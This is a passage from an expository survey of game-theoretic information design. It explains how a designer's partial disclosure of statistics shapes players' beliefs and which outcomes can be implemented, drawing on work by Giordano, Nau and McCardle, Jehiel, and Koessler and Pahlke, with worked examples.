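2. In the block for a, keep some message profiles and exclude the rest, so that every line of the block contains exactly kₐ kept profiles. A line consists of the profiles that differ only in one player's copy.
3. Publish that the excluded profiles never occur.
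4. The players now believe that all the kept profiles are equally likely.
5. For each a with μ(a) > 0, choose one kept profile in its block and let the true process draw it with probability μ(a).

The second step is always possible. The designer numbers the copies of each recommendation from 0 to k − 1 and keeps a message profile if the sum of its copy numbers leaves a remainder below kₐ when divided by k. Along a line, only one copy number changes, and it takes each value from 0 to k − 1, so each remainder occurs once and the line contains kₐ kept profiles. Giordano builds the same kind of pattern one player at a time, by stacking shifted versions of a smaller pattern.

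Because the counts are equal along every line, a player learns nothing from which copy of a recommendation arrives. With two players, each copy of a₁ appears in k₍a₁,b₎ kept profiles in the block for (a₁, b). A player who hears that copy therefore assigns b the probability k₍a₁,b₎ divided by the sum of these counts over all b, which is the conditional probability of b given a₁ under p. Obeying is optimal because p is a correlated equilibrium. With more players, every count is multiplied by the same power of k, which cancels.

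The published statement is true because the process draws only kept profiles. Any other process that draws only kept profiles would also make the statement true, and the players would hold the same belief. The designer can therefore publish the statement first and decide later which coherent profiles the players will choose, and how often.

### A worked example with four messages each

Giordano applies this method to a game whose only correlated equilibrium puts probability 1/6 on each of (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₁), and 1/3 on each of (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂). The following payoffs give that equilibrium.

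| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **a₂** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Here the four obedience inequalities form a chain:

2μ₁₁ ≥ μ₁₂ ≥ μ₂₂ ≥ 2μ₂₁ ≥ 2μ₁₁.

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all of its terms are equal, and the four probabilities must be in the ratio 1:2:1:2.

The designer wants (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁) each to occur a third of the time, and (a₂, b₂) never to occur. Recommendations alone cannot achieve this under any loss in Giordano's class. In equilibrium, the two profiles with b₁ are equally likely, and so are the two with b₂. Each profile with b₂ is more likely than each with b₁, and therefore has a higher derivative of the loss. The condition for direct implementation then requires the players to choose b₁ as often as in equilibrium, a third of the time, but in the desired outcome they choose it two thirds of the time.

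With k = 6, the general construction would give each player 12 messages. But only the ratio of the counts matters, so blocks of side 2 are enough. Each line has one kept profile where the action is b₁ and two where it is b₂. The table shows the resulting belief.

| | m₁′ → b₁ | m₂′ → b₁ | m₃′ → b₂ | m₄′ → b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **m₁ → a₁** | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| **m₂ → a₁** | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
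| **m₃ → a₂** | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| **m₄ → a₂** | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The designer publishes that the four message profiles marked 0 never occur, which leaves twelve. Two of them lead to (a₁, b₁), four to (a₁, b₂), two to (a₂, b₁) and four to (a₂, b₂), so the belief about actions matches the equilibrium.

A row player who hears m₁ knows that the column player heard m₁′, m₃′ or m₄′, each with probability 1/3. The column player plays b₁ only after hearing m₁′. Playing a₁ yields 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 and playing a₂ yields 1 · 2/3 = 2/3, so the row player is indifferent and willing to play a₁. A column player who hears m₁′ thinks that m₁ and m₃ are equally likely, and is also indifferent.

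The true process draws (m₁, m₁′), (m₁, m₃′) and (m₃, m₁′) with probability 1/3 each. All three are among the twelve kept profiles, and they produce the desired outcome. On average, the row player earns 2/3, as expected, and the column player earns 2/3 instead of the expected 1/2.

A simpler design would also work in this game, because the players' actions are independent in equilibrium. The designer could give the row player one message for each action, give the column player one message for b₁ and two for b₂, and publish nothing. The designer must exclude some message profiles when the equilibrium is correlated, as in the best symmetric equilibrium of Aumann's Chicken, where the players are both cautious with probability one half and never both aggressive. With two copies of each recommendation, the designer would keep all four profiles that recommend caution to both players, two of the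 four for each mixed pair of actions, and none that recommend aggression to both.

### Rational and irrational payoffs

The construction requires rational probabilities because a player with a uniform belief finds the probability of an action by counting profiles. If payoffs are rational, a suitable equilibrium exists. The obedience inequalities then have rational coefficients, and each corner of the polytope of correlated equilibria solves a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so its probabilities are rational. The average of the corners is a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, and it gives positive probability to every coherent profile. The designer can use this one equilibrium to implement any jointly coherent outcome.

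Suppose the payoff of 2 in the zero-sum game were √2 instead. In the only correlated equilibrium, each player would choose their first action with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.4142, which no ratio of message counts can equal. But a designer could give each player 70 messages, 29 of them for the first action. The believed probability would then be 29/70, or about 0.4143, and a player would gain less than 0.0002 by ignoring the messages. The theorem leaves open whether the designer could eliminate this gain by disclosing something more complex than a list of excluded profiles.

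Many games don't have this problem even if their payoffs are irrational. Roger Myerson called a game elementary if it has a correlated equilibrium that recommends every action with positive probability and in which players would strictly lose by disobeying any recommendation. As Viossat (2008) explains in *Properties and applications of dual reduction*, a designer can mix a small amount of any distribution into such an equilibrium without giving anyone a reason to disobey. The designer can therefore adjust the equilibrium so that every action profile has a positive, rational probability, and can then implement every outcome exactly. Chicken is elementary, but the zero-sum game is not, because its only equilibrium leaves both players indifferent.

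### What an outside bettor could win

Nau and McCardle (1990) introduced the term "joint coherence" in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* for a standard of rationality that applies to groups. They extended Bruno de Finetti's argument that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Suppose an observer knows the payoffs of a game but not what the players will do. A player who chooses action j over action k must think j is at least as good. They should therefore accept a small bet that applies only if they play j, and that pays what j earns minus what k would have earned against the others' actual choices. The observer takes the other side of every such bet and sets each stake at zero or more. Nau and McCardle call an action profile jointly coherent if no choice of stakes lets the observer win when the players play that profile without risking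 a loss at some other profile.

An action profile has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium exactly when no combination of bets the players accept lets an observer win at that profile without risking a loss at another. Under a distribution μ over action profiles, the expected value of each bet to the player is the left-hand side of an obedience inequality, so in a correlated equilibrium the players do not expect to lose on any combination of bets. If the observer could never lose and would win at some profile with positive probability, the players' expected value would be negative, a contradiction. The converse follows from linear programming duality, which implies that either an equilibrium supports the profile or a set of winning stakes exists.

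One of their examples has the following payoffs.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

The row player always does better with T, so R makes sense only for a column player who expects the row player to make a mistake. The observer bets at a stake of 2 that a row player who chooses B would have done better with T, and at a stake of 1 that a column player who chooses R would have done better with L. At (B, R), the observer wins 2 from the row player and loses 1 to the column player, for a net gain of 1. The observer also gains 2 at (B, L) and 1 at (T, R), and breaks even at (T, L). Only (T, L) is coherent, so it is the only profile a designer can implement.

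Joint coherence also excludes some actions that a player could defend by claiming to outguess the other. In another of Nau and McCardle's examples, T is the row player's best reply to R, R is the column player's best reply to B, B is the best reply to L, and L is the best reply to T. Each of these four actions makes sense under some belief about a rational opponent. But each player also has a middle action, and the observer can choose stakes that win 1 if one player avoids the middle and 3 if both do, so joint coherence excludes all four. A designer can't exploit such beliefs because all players select the same q, and players who share a belief cannot all expect to outguess one another.

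The bets do not protect the players from bad outcomes. Nau (2011) points out in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games* that the bets depend only on how a player's own action changes that player's payoff, not on what the player gains or loses from others' actions. The two divisions that always choose different standards earn nothing, but their behaviour is jointly coherent because every mismatch has positive probability in the mixed equilibrium.

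Joint coherence also protects the players only against an observer who has no information about which actions to expect, whereas the designer knows the true process. In the three-message device, the column player always chooses b₁ against a₁. The player would accept a bet that pays the payoff difference between b₁ and b₂, because its expected value is zero under the selected belief. The designer could take the other side and win 2 every time. More generally, if an outcome is not a correlated equilibrium, some obedience inequality fails, and anyone who knows the outcome can profit on average from the corresponding bet.

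### No influence and complete control

Messages cannot change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma such as Aumann's. Cooperating is strictly worse than defecting whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only coherent profile. The same holds in any game where repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated actions leaves a single profile, such as Nau and McCardle's example with T and L.

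At the other extreme, a designer has complete control if the game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player chooses every action with positive probability, at least when payoffs are rational numbers. Every profile is then coherent. This is true of the coordination game, Chicken, the zero-sum game and the game with h, m and l.

Such control also does not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. Viossat studies tight games, in which every correlated equilibrium leaves players indifferent between obeying and switching to any other action, and proves that every tight game has a fully mixed Nash equilibrium. Nitzan had shown in 2005 that when two players have the same number of actions, whatever that number is, some tight games stay tight after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs.

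A unique Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises offers no protection either. Nau and McCardle give this example, which Aumann provided.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 6, 6 |
| **B** | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **C** | 10, 5 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| **D** | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (D, d), where each player earns 7. But a correlated equilibrium puts probability 1/6 on each of the six profiles worth 10 to one player and 5 to the other. A row player told to play A expects 7.5 from obeying and at most 6 from any other action. Players strictly prefer to obey in both equilibria, so they will still obey if one mixes the two and adds a little weight to every other profile. All sixteen profiles are therefore coherent, and a designer could have the players choose (A, a) every time and earn nothing.

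### What the designer can earn

Suppose the designer's payoff is v(a) when the players choose profile a. The designer's average payoff is an average of v over the profiles that occur, so it can't exceed the largest v(a) among coherent profiles. The designer can achieve this maximum by always sending the same message profile. If the players knew the true process, the designer would instead have to choose the correlated equilibrium with the highest average v, which often mixes several profiles.

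This table compares the two cases for four of the games. Each range runs from the worst outcome a hostile designer can cause to the best a friendly one can achieve.

| Game | Average payoff | Players know the process | Any messages and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both players together | 2 | 2 |
| Aumann's Chicken | Both players together | 7.2 to 10.5 | 0 to 12 |
| Two divisions | Both players together | 4/3 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
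| Zero-sum game | Row player | 2/3 | 0 to 2 |

The designer gains most from partial disclosure in Chicken, whether friendly or hostile. In the coordination game, a friendly designer gains nothing because players who know the process can already coordinate every time, but a hostile one can prevent them from ever coordinating. All these figures assume that the players don't notice that the messages they receive vary less than they expect.

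A computer can find the coherent profiles by maximising each profile's probability over all correlated equilibria and checking whether the maximum is positive. In *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, Nau (2025) pairs the search for equilibrium probabilities with a search for winning bets, and notes that Excel's Solver can handle both. The observer can also add together the stakes that win against different profiles, so that a single set of stakes exposes every incoherent profile.

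### Independence from the loss

When the designer could send only recommendations, whether the two divisions obeyed depended on the loss. A hostile designer who can send more messages doesn't need to know which loss they use. The designer can give division 1 two messages for A and one for B, give division 2 one for A and two for B, and publish nothing. Every symmetric, strictly convex loss then selects the uniform belief over the nine message profiles. That belief matches the mixed equilibrium, so the divisions obey even if they always receive opposite recommendations.

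The general construction works in the same way because it leads players to a uniform belief over the kept profiles. Two players would agree on this belief even if they used different losses from Giordano's class. The proof that incoherent profiles are unreachable relies on steepness, which all losses in the class share. The set of implementable outcomes is therefore the same for the whole class. Players who minimised squared distance would also form the uniform belief, so a designer could lead them to every jointly coherent outcome. The designer could also lead them to some incoherent outcomes, such as both players choosing B in the earlier example.

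### How much depends on splitting messages

The designer has this freedom because the players' beliefs depend on how the messages are listed. In the three-message device, the row player assigns probability 1/3 to b₁ only because one of the column player's three messages leads to it. Suppose the players instead treated m₂′ and m₃′ as two versions of one recommendation that share its weight, as in Grünwald's remedy, and did the same with m₂ and m₃. Each player would then think the other equally likely to choose either action. A column player who heard m₁′ would expect to lose 1 from b₁ and 1/2 from b₂, so they would disobey.

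The general construction still works under this remedy if all actions have equal weight. It gives every action the same number of copies, so when each action's weight is divided among its copies, all message profiles still have equal weight. In the example with four messages each, the players would initially assign probability 1/4 to each action profile. The designer's statement excludes half of the message profiles that lead to b₁ and none of those that lead to b₂. The players treat this exclusion as evidence about the actions themselves, so they lower their probability of b₁ from 1/2 to 1/3.

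This inference is reasonable only if the remaining pairs are about equally likely, and the designer has disclosed nothing to suggest that they are. The true process in the example uses three of the twelve pairs. By Grünwald's standard, the players' belief is as arbitrary as the uniform belief in Chicken.

Requiring the designer to publish how often each player is told to take each action would be more effective than changing the weights. The players would then have correct beliefs about the frequency of every action, so in any implementable outcome each player would choose each action as often as in some correlated equilibrium. In the zero-sum game, both players would choose their first action exactly a third of the time. The designer could still choose how the actions are correlated, but the row player's average payoff would lie between 1/3 and 4/3, as with recommendations alone under Shannon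 entropy, instead of between 0 and 2.

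## Disclosing statistics about how others play

Many people who publish statistics have only a record of what others did, so they cannot write the messages themselves. An auction house knows last year's bids, and an employer knows how often staff volunteered for extra shifts. Koessler and Pahlke (2025), in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, imagine a designer who has a spreadsheet with one row per past play of a game and one column per role. The designer can share the whole sheet, delete columns, or replace several columns with a summary, such as whether at least two people took a certain action. New players read the result before they choose their actions.

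Unlike a random draw of messages, behaviour responds to disclosure, so publishing an average can change the next one. Researchers therefore look for steady states, in which people who read the statistics act in a way that reproduces them. When players see the full statistics and choose independently, the steady states are the Nash equilibria.

### Averages over similar situations

In Philippe Jehiel's 2005 model of analogy-based expectations, each player groups an opponent's decision points into classes and knows only how often the opponent takes each action in a class as a whole. These frequencies are averages in which decision points that arise more often count for more. The player settles on one belief, that the opponent follows these average frequencies at every decision point in the class.

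Suppose two players alternate for up to six turns, with player 1 moving at turns 1, 3 and 5. The player whose turn it is can stop the game or pass. Someone who stops at turn t gets t + 2, and the other player gets t. If player 2 passes at turn 6, the game ends with 8 for player 1 and 7 for player 2. Player 2 would stop at turn 6, because stopping gives 8 instead of 7. At earlier turns, stopping is better than passing to an opponent who would stop at the next turn, so player 1 would stop at turn 5, player 2 at turn 4, and so on back to turn 1. Player 1 therefore stops at turn 1, and the payoffs are 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

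Now suppose each player knows only how often the other stops, averaged over all of the other's turns. In one steady state, both players pass until turn 6, where player 2 stops. Player 2 therefore stops at one turn out of three. At turn 5, player 1 can get 7 by stopping, and expects (1/3) · 6 + (2/3) · 8 = 7⅓ from passing. Passing looks even better at turns 1 and 3. Player 2 knows that player 1 always passes, so player 2 does best by waiting until turn 6. Player 1 gets 6 and player 2 gets 8. Player 1 keeps making the mistake of passing at turn 5 because the average doesn't show that player 2 always stops at turn 6.

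The subjects of Huck and colleagues, who saw frequencies pooled over several games, eventually behaved as this model predicts.

### Filling gaps in an archive

In Ran Spiegler's 2021 model, players have two kinds of information. News access is what a player learns about the current situation, like a message in a standard game. Archival access is what the player knows about how variables, including other people's actions, have moved together in the past. This knowledge usually covers some groups of variables but not all of them jointly, and the player fills in the rest by maximising Shannon entropy.

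Suppose the archive contains the joint frequencies of x and y, and those of y and z, but never all three together. The entropy of all three variables is the entropy of (x, y) plus the average entropy of z once x and y are known. The archive fixes the first term. The second term is largest when x provides no information about z beyond what y provides. The selected belief is therefore

q(x, y, z) = p(x, y) · p(z | y),

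where p denotes the frequencies in the archive. The player treats y as the only link between x and z.

For example, suppose a firm can adopt standard A or B, earning 1 if it matches its partner and 0 otherwise, or a neutral standard that always pays 0.75. Demand is high half the time, and the partner adopts A when demand is high and B when it is low. The firm observes demand, but its archive only shows how demand and the partner's choice each relate to a press index, which is high in 80% of high-demand periods and 20% of low-demand ones. When demand is high, the firm thinks the partner will choose A with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. This is less than 0.75, so it picks the neutral standard. If the archive recorded demand and the partner's choice together, the firm would match every time and earn 1.

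Spiegler takes each player's archive as given, whereas Giordano lets a designer choose it.

### Past bids as an auctioneer's tool

Jehiel had already studied an auctioneer who faces this choice in 2011. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose a strong bidder's value for the item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and a weak bidder's is independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the bidders know how each of them has bid in the past, the strong bidder bids less aggressively than the weak one, and sometimes loses despite valuing the item more.

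Jehiel's auctioneer publishes past bids without the bidders' names. Each bidder then expects the rival's bid to come from the pooled list, so both bid the same amount for any given value. The bidder with the higher value always wins. In the steady state, each bids the average of the values below their own in the pooled distribution, which is half their value if that value is at most 1.

The auctioneer's expected revenue in this example is about 0.473. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's bid, would raise 0.417, because bidders do best there by bidding their true values whatever others do. Jehiel proved that anonymous disclosure raises more than the second-price auction for any two bidders with different, independent value distributions. He also showed that an auctioneer who runs several formats, and publishes the bids without saying which format they came from, can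 earn more than the best possible auction would raise from fully informed bidders.

Partial records can also cause harm that no auctioneer can fix, as Jehiel and Konrad Mierendorff showed in 2024. In their model, some bidders rely on records of past bids and the items' eventual values, but the records omit bidders' first impressions of the items. Suppose an item is worth 1 or 0 to a bidder, with an 80% chance of 1 after a good first impression and 20% after a bad one. Good and bad impressions are equally common. The rival always has the same impression as the bidder and bids high only after a good one, so the rival's bid adds no information to the bidder's own impression.

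The records show only that the item was worth 1 in 80% of the cases in which the rival bid high. If the rival bids high, a bidder with a good impression who treats this as separate evidence calculates a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, that the item is worth 1. This bidder will pay up to 0.94 to beat a high bid, although the item is worth only 0.8 on average. Jehiel and Mierendorff proved that when such bidders compete with fully informed ones and impressions are correlated, no auction format always gives the item to the person who values it most.

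### Messages and actions together

Giordano extends his model so that the disclosed moments can concern behaviour. The true process η is now a distribution over pairs (m, a) of a message profile and an action profile, and the designer publishes averages of functions of both. Players select a belief q over such pairs by minimising the loss, as before. They need not know how others respond to messages. An outcome is implementable if it is the distribution of actions under η and players behave optimally, meaning that for every message mᵢ and action aᵢ that are possible together under q, aᵢ is a best response given q, mᵢ and aᵢ.

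Giordano proves that, when payoffs are rational numbers, the implementable outcomes are still exactly the jointly coherent ones, so the designer gains nothing from the players' extra uncertainty.

Relabelling shows that the designer gains nothing. In any design of the new kind, we can treat each pair (mᵢ, aᵢ) as a single message to player i, who responds by taking action aᵢ. The distributions, the published moments and the loss are unchanged, so the players select the same belief and the same actions are optimal. The designer could therefore already implement the same outcome by disclosing statistics about messages alone. This half of the proof doesn't need rational payoffs.

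The designer loses nothing either. In the earlier construction, players respond to each message profile m with definite actions σ(m) and know only that certain message profiles never occur. The designer now publishes one statement about pairs of message and action profiles, which rules out every pair whose actions differ from σ(m) or whose message profile was already excluded. The remaining pairs correspond one to one to the message profiles that players considered possible before. Players again think they are all equally likely, so their incentives are the same. In the zero-sum game with three messages per player, the 9 message profiles and 4 action profiles make 36 pairs. The statement rules out 27 of them and leaves each of the other 9 with probability 1/9.

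The designer still needs the messages. If statistics are available only for actions, the relabelling turns each action into its own message, which is direct implementation. The set of possible outcomes then depends on the loss and can be much smaller.

The result also depends on requiring every action that players consider possible to be optimal, even if nobody ever takes it. Giordano's players therefore never suspect one another of making mistakes, but Jehiel's can. In the six-turn game, player 1 expects player 2 to pass at turn 6 two times out of three, although passing there would cost player 2 money.

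This difference affects which outcomes are possible. In every correlated equilibrium of that game, player 1 stops at turn 1. Play never continues past turn 6, because player 2 would gain by stopping there. And if the latest turn at which play ever stops were after turn 1, the player who moves just before it would gain by stopping one turn earlier. The steady state in which play reaches turn 6 is therefore not jointly coherent, so Giordano's result does not carry over to players who, like Jehiel's, apply an average to situations where playing that way makes no sense for the opponent.

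### Worst-case players and self-confirming equilibrium

Ehud Lehrer's *Partially Specified Probabilities* (2012) extends Nash equilibrium to players who judge each strategy by its worst case. In a partially specified equilibrium, each player knows the expected values of some functions of each opponent's action. The plausible set contains every combination of opponents' mixed strategies consistent with these values. Each player chooses a mixed strategy that maximizes their lowest expected payoff over this set.

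Koessler and Pahlke allow a wider range of disclosures. Let s be a profile of strategies, one per player. A feedback function φᵢ specifies what player i sees when everyone plays according to s. The plausible set Σᵢ(s) contains every combination s₋ᵢ of the others' strategies that would have looked the same to player i. A profile s* is a maxmin self-confirming equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ,

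min uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ min uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where both minima run over s₋ᵢ in Σᵢ(s*). The equilibrium is self-confirming because the others' true strategies are always in the plausible set, so players never see anything that contradicts their view. If φᵢ reveals everything, this is Nash equilibrium. If it reveals only moments of each opponent's strategy, it is Lehrer's equilibrium.

One of Koessler and Pahlke's examples shows that both players can benefit when one of them knows less.

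| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 4 | 3, 7 |
| **B** | −1, 3 | 5, 2 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 plays T a quarter of the time and player 2 plays L two fifths of the time, and their average payoffs are 2.6 and 3.25. If player 1 instead learns nothing about player 2's behaviour, while player 2 sees everything, player 1 picks T, which guarantees at least 2, whereas B might yield −1. Player 2 responds with R, and the payoffs are 3 and 7.

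Player 1 does not have to be extremely cautious for this to work. Koessler and Pahlke also consider players who give weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. T is then worth 2α + 3(1 − α) and B is worth −α + 5(1 − α), so player 1 prefers T when α is greater than 2/5.

This kind of disclosure loses its effect if players can see enough of their own results. *Analysis of information feedback and selfconfirming equilibrium* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) shows that Lehrer's equilibrium coincides with Nash equilibrium when players observe their own payoffs and receive separate information about each opponent. Since this information does not depend on a player's own action, it reveals the average payoff every action would have given, and any remaining doubt does not affect the choice. Koessler and Pahlke avoid this by assuming that each person plays only once and does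 not learn what earlier players in the same role earned.

### When an equilibrium exists

Some disclosures leave no steady state. In the same game, suppose player 1 learns the exact frequency of L unless it lies in some range around 2/5, in which case player 1 learns only that it is in the range. Player 1 prefers T when L is more frequent than 2/5 and B when it is less frequent. If the frequency is above the range, player 1 plays T. If it is inside the range, player 1 fears the upper end and also plays T. In both cases, player 2 responds by never playing L. If the frequency is below the range, player 1 plays B, and player 2 responds by always playing L. Player 2's response therefore contradicts the starting frequency in all three cases.

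The problem is that the plausible set jumps from a single point to a range. To determine when equilibria exist, Koessler and Pahlke replace each player's payoff with its worst-case value over the plausible set. A maxmin self-confirming equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. The usual existence proof works if worst-case payoffs change continuously with the true strategies, which requires the plausible set to change continuously too.

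Every finite game has an equilibrium if the feedback is linear in the players' strategies. The moments in Lehrer's model are linear, and so is a sum of several players' frequencies. With three or more players, the frequency with which two opponents act alike generally isn't linear, because it depends on the product of their probabilities. Battigalli and colleagues point out that Lehrer stated an existence theorem but omitted the proof.

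### How many people volunteer

Koessler and Pahlke apply their model to a public good worth 1 to each of n people. Anyone can volunteer to help produce it at a personal cost c. In one version, each volunteer fails independently with probability 1/2, so k volunteers produce the good with probability 1 − (1/2)^k. The k-th volunteer raises this probability by (1/2)^k.

Let n = 10 and c = 1/3. The first volunteer adds 1/2 to each person's payoff, which is more than the cost c, but a second would add only 1/4. Exactly one person therefore volunteers in a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. The k-th volunteer adds 10 · (1/2)^k to the group's payoff, which exceeds 1/3 for k up to 4. The optimal number of volunteers is therefore four, which gives the group a total payoff of about 8.04, compared with 4.67 for one volunteer.

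The designer can get four volunteers by disclosing only whether at least one person volunteers. Each of the four already knows that they are volunteering, so they learn nothing about the others from the announcement. In the worst case nobody else volunteers, and their own effort adds 1/2. Each of the other six learns that someone else volunteers, and in the worst case only one person does. A second volunteer would add 1/4, so they stay out.

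When the cost is 1/10, three people volunteer in the Nash equilibrium, but the optimum is six. The designer can achieve the optimum by disclosing only whether at least three people volunteer. In both cases, the announcement amounts to disclosing a moment, because it reveals that an event occurs 100% of the time.

This disclosure makes the optimum possible but does not guarantee it. The same announcement also supports one, seven or ten volunteers, because the argument for four volunteers applies to each. Koessler and Pahlke find disclosures that leave only one possible number of volunteers, but it is the lowest number in any Nash equilibrium. At a cost of 1/3, for example, publishing whether there are no volunteers, one, or more than one ensures that exactly one person volunteers. Such a disclosure can still be useful, because it prevents the coordination failures that occur when everyone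 decides at random whether to volunteer.

The optimum also requires a fair amount of caution. Koessler and Pahlke calculate how much for a different disclosure, which shows each person the records of some individuals and nothing about the rest. At a cost of 1/3, each of the four volunteers sees that six people stay out but learns nothing about the other three. In the worst case their own effort adds 1/2, and in the best case, where the other three all volunteer, it adds 1/16. They volunteer if

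α · 1/2 + (1 − α) · 1/16 ≥ 1/3,

which means α must be at least 13/21, or about 0.62. At a cost of 1/10, each of the six volunteers also sees the records of two others who volunteer. The two contributions are then 1/8 and 1/64, and α must be at least 27/35, or about 0.77. The public announcements require even more caution, about 0.67 and 0.80, because the best case is then that all nine others volunteer.

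If volunteers never fail and one is enough to produce the good, the designer can get everyone to volunteer by disclosing only a lower bound on how often each person does. The bound can be as high as the frequency in the symmetric Nash equilibrium, which is 11.5% for ten people and a cost c of 1/3. Having everyone volunteer is wasteful, but each person gets 1 − c, the same as the average payoff in that equilibrium, and the good is certain to be produced.

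### Public goods and oligopoly

When people can contribute any amount between 0 and 1, the effect of vague statistics depends on how contributions combine. In Koessler and Pahlke's model, each person's payoff is f(average contribution) minus c times their own contribution. Suppose there are five people and c = 0.56.

If f(x) = 3x − x², each additional contribution is worth less than the one before, so people contribute more when they fear that others contribute little. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, everyone contributes 0.1 and gets 0.234. If the designer discloses nothing, each person plans for the case in which nobody else contributes and therefore contributes 0.5, as much as the whole group does in the Nash equilibrium. Each then gets 0.97. Koessler and Pahlke prove that contributions cannot exceed the smaller of 1 and n times the highest average contribution in a Nash equilibrium,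 and that the designer can always reach this bound when f is concave, as it is here.

Now suppose f(x) = 2x², so that contributions reinforce one another. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the other four contribute at least 3 in total. Everyone contributing 1 is a Nash equilibrium. It can still be sustained if people learn only that each of the others contributes at least 0.8, because the worst-case total is 3.2. If they learn only that each contributes at least 0.7, the worst-case total is 2.8 and everyone stops contributing. With such production functions, coarser feedback can only lower the highest contribution that the designer can sustain. With functions that are first convex and then concave, coarser feedback raises contributions if a single full contribution is worth its cost to the contributor, but can otherwise make them collapse.

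This collapse happens because the players consider every plausible case, however unlikely. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) instead lets players hold any set of conjectures consistent with the feedback, and worry that even these may be wrong. Making the feedback coarser then never eliminates an equilibrium.

When firms choose how much to produce, the worst case for each is that its rivals produce a lot. Suppose each of two firms earns s − s² − s·r, where s is its own output and r is its rival's. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If they colluded, each would produce 1/4 and earn 1/8. A designer can achieve the collusive outcome by disclosing only that each firm's output lies between 0 and 1/2. Each firm then fears that its rival will produce 1/2, and the best response to that is to produce 1/4. This is the only equilibrium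 under that disclosure.

Koessler and Pahlke prove the same for any number of firms in this class of games. They also show that, whatever is disclosed, output in a symmetric equilibrium never exceeds output in the Nash equilibrium. A rival's true output is always among those a firm considers plausible, so a firm that assumes the worst case never underestimates it. Vague industry statistics can therefore help these producers at consumers' expense, but not the reverse.

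### Where worst-case players can be led

Worst-case players can also reach outcomes that are not jointly coherent. In one of Koessler and Pahlke's games, player 2 earns 1 from L and 0 from R, whatever player 1 does. The table lists player 1's payoffs.

| Player 1's action | If player 2 plays L | If player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | −3 |
| **M** | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |

Since player 2 always does better with L, the only correlated equilibrium is (T, L). Suppose player 1 learns only that player 2 plays L at least 60% of the time. In the worst case, T yields 3 · 0.6 − 3 · 0.4 = 0.6, M yields 1.2 and B yields 1. Player 1 therefore chooses M, although player 2 in fact always plays L. Player 1 makes the same choice for any published lower bound between 1/2 and 3/4.

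A lower bound is not a moment, and in this game any moment of player 2's behaviour reveals either everything or nothing, so Lehrer's model cannot produce M. But a worst-case player who learns nothing chooses B, which is not jointly coherent either.

Player 1 rejects T because of doubt about whether player 2 will avoid a dominated action, not because of worst-case planning itself. A player who maximises entropy subject to the same lower bound would believe that L has probability 60%, the plausible value closest to 1/2, and would also choose M. More generally, Battigalli and colleagues prove that if players can randomise freely, every strategy in a maxmin self-confirming equilibrium is also optimal under some belief about which plausible strategies the others use. Giordano rules out the doubt about player 2, because player 1 could consider R possible only if it were optimal for player 2. Elliot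 Lipnowski and Evan Sadler rule it out by assuming that players expect others' behaviour to be rationalisable. Player 1 would then choose T in this game.

In other games, caution protects players from outcomes that Giordano's designer can impose. The others' true strategies are always among those a worst-case player considers plausible, so the player's true average payoff is at least the worst-case payoff of the chosen strategy. That worst-case payoff is at least what the player could guarantee with no information. In the zero-sum game, the row player can guarantee an average of 2/3, and the column player can guarantee losing no more than 2/3 on average. The row player therefore gets exactly 2/3, whatever the designer discloses about how they play.

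Neither set of reachable outcomes contains the other, as the following table shows. The middle column assumes the designer can also send messages, as in Giordano's model.

| Outcome | Giordano's players | Worst-case players |
|---|---|---|
| (M, L) in the game above | Not reachable | Reachable |
| Always (a₁, b₁) in the zero-sum game | Reachable | Not reachable |
| Two divisions always choose different standards | Reachable | Not reachable |
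| Four of ten people volunteer, c = 1/3 | Reachable | Reachable |
| Nobody volunteers, c = 1/3 | Reachable | Not reachable |

The third row depends on the players' ability to randomise. Each division can guarantee an average of 2/3 by choosing its preferred standard a third of the time, but only if it commits to the result of the draw. Battigalli and colleagues call this commitment a strong assumption, since a cautious player may not want to take the action drawn. If the divisions had to choose without randomising and learned nothing about each other, both standards would have a worst-case payoff of 0. The divisions would then be indifferent between the standards, and could choose different ones every time.

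## Persuading one decision maker who knows only part of the signal's statistics

Giordano also applies his model to a single decision maker, as in Bayesian persuasion. The set of states θ is finite, and a known prior p₀ gives each state positive probability. The true process η is now a distribution over state-message pairs in which the states occur with the frequencies in p₀. The designer discloses the prior and any other moments of η. The decision maker selects a belief q over these pairs and updates it as the players in a game do.

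The disclosed moments may leave open how likely each message is in each state, and the selected belief fills this in.

### The judge who always convicts

In the standard example, the prior probability of guilt is 1/3, and the judge convicts if the posterior probability is at least 1/2. A judge who knows the whole signal convicts at most 2/3 of the time.

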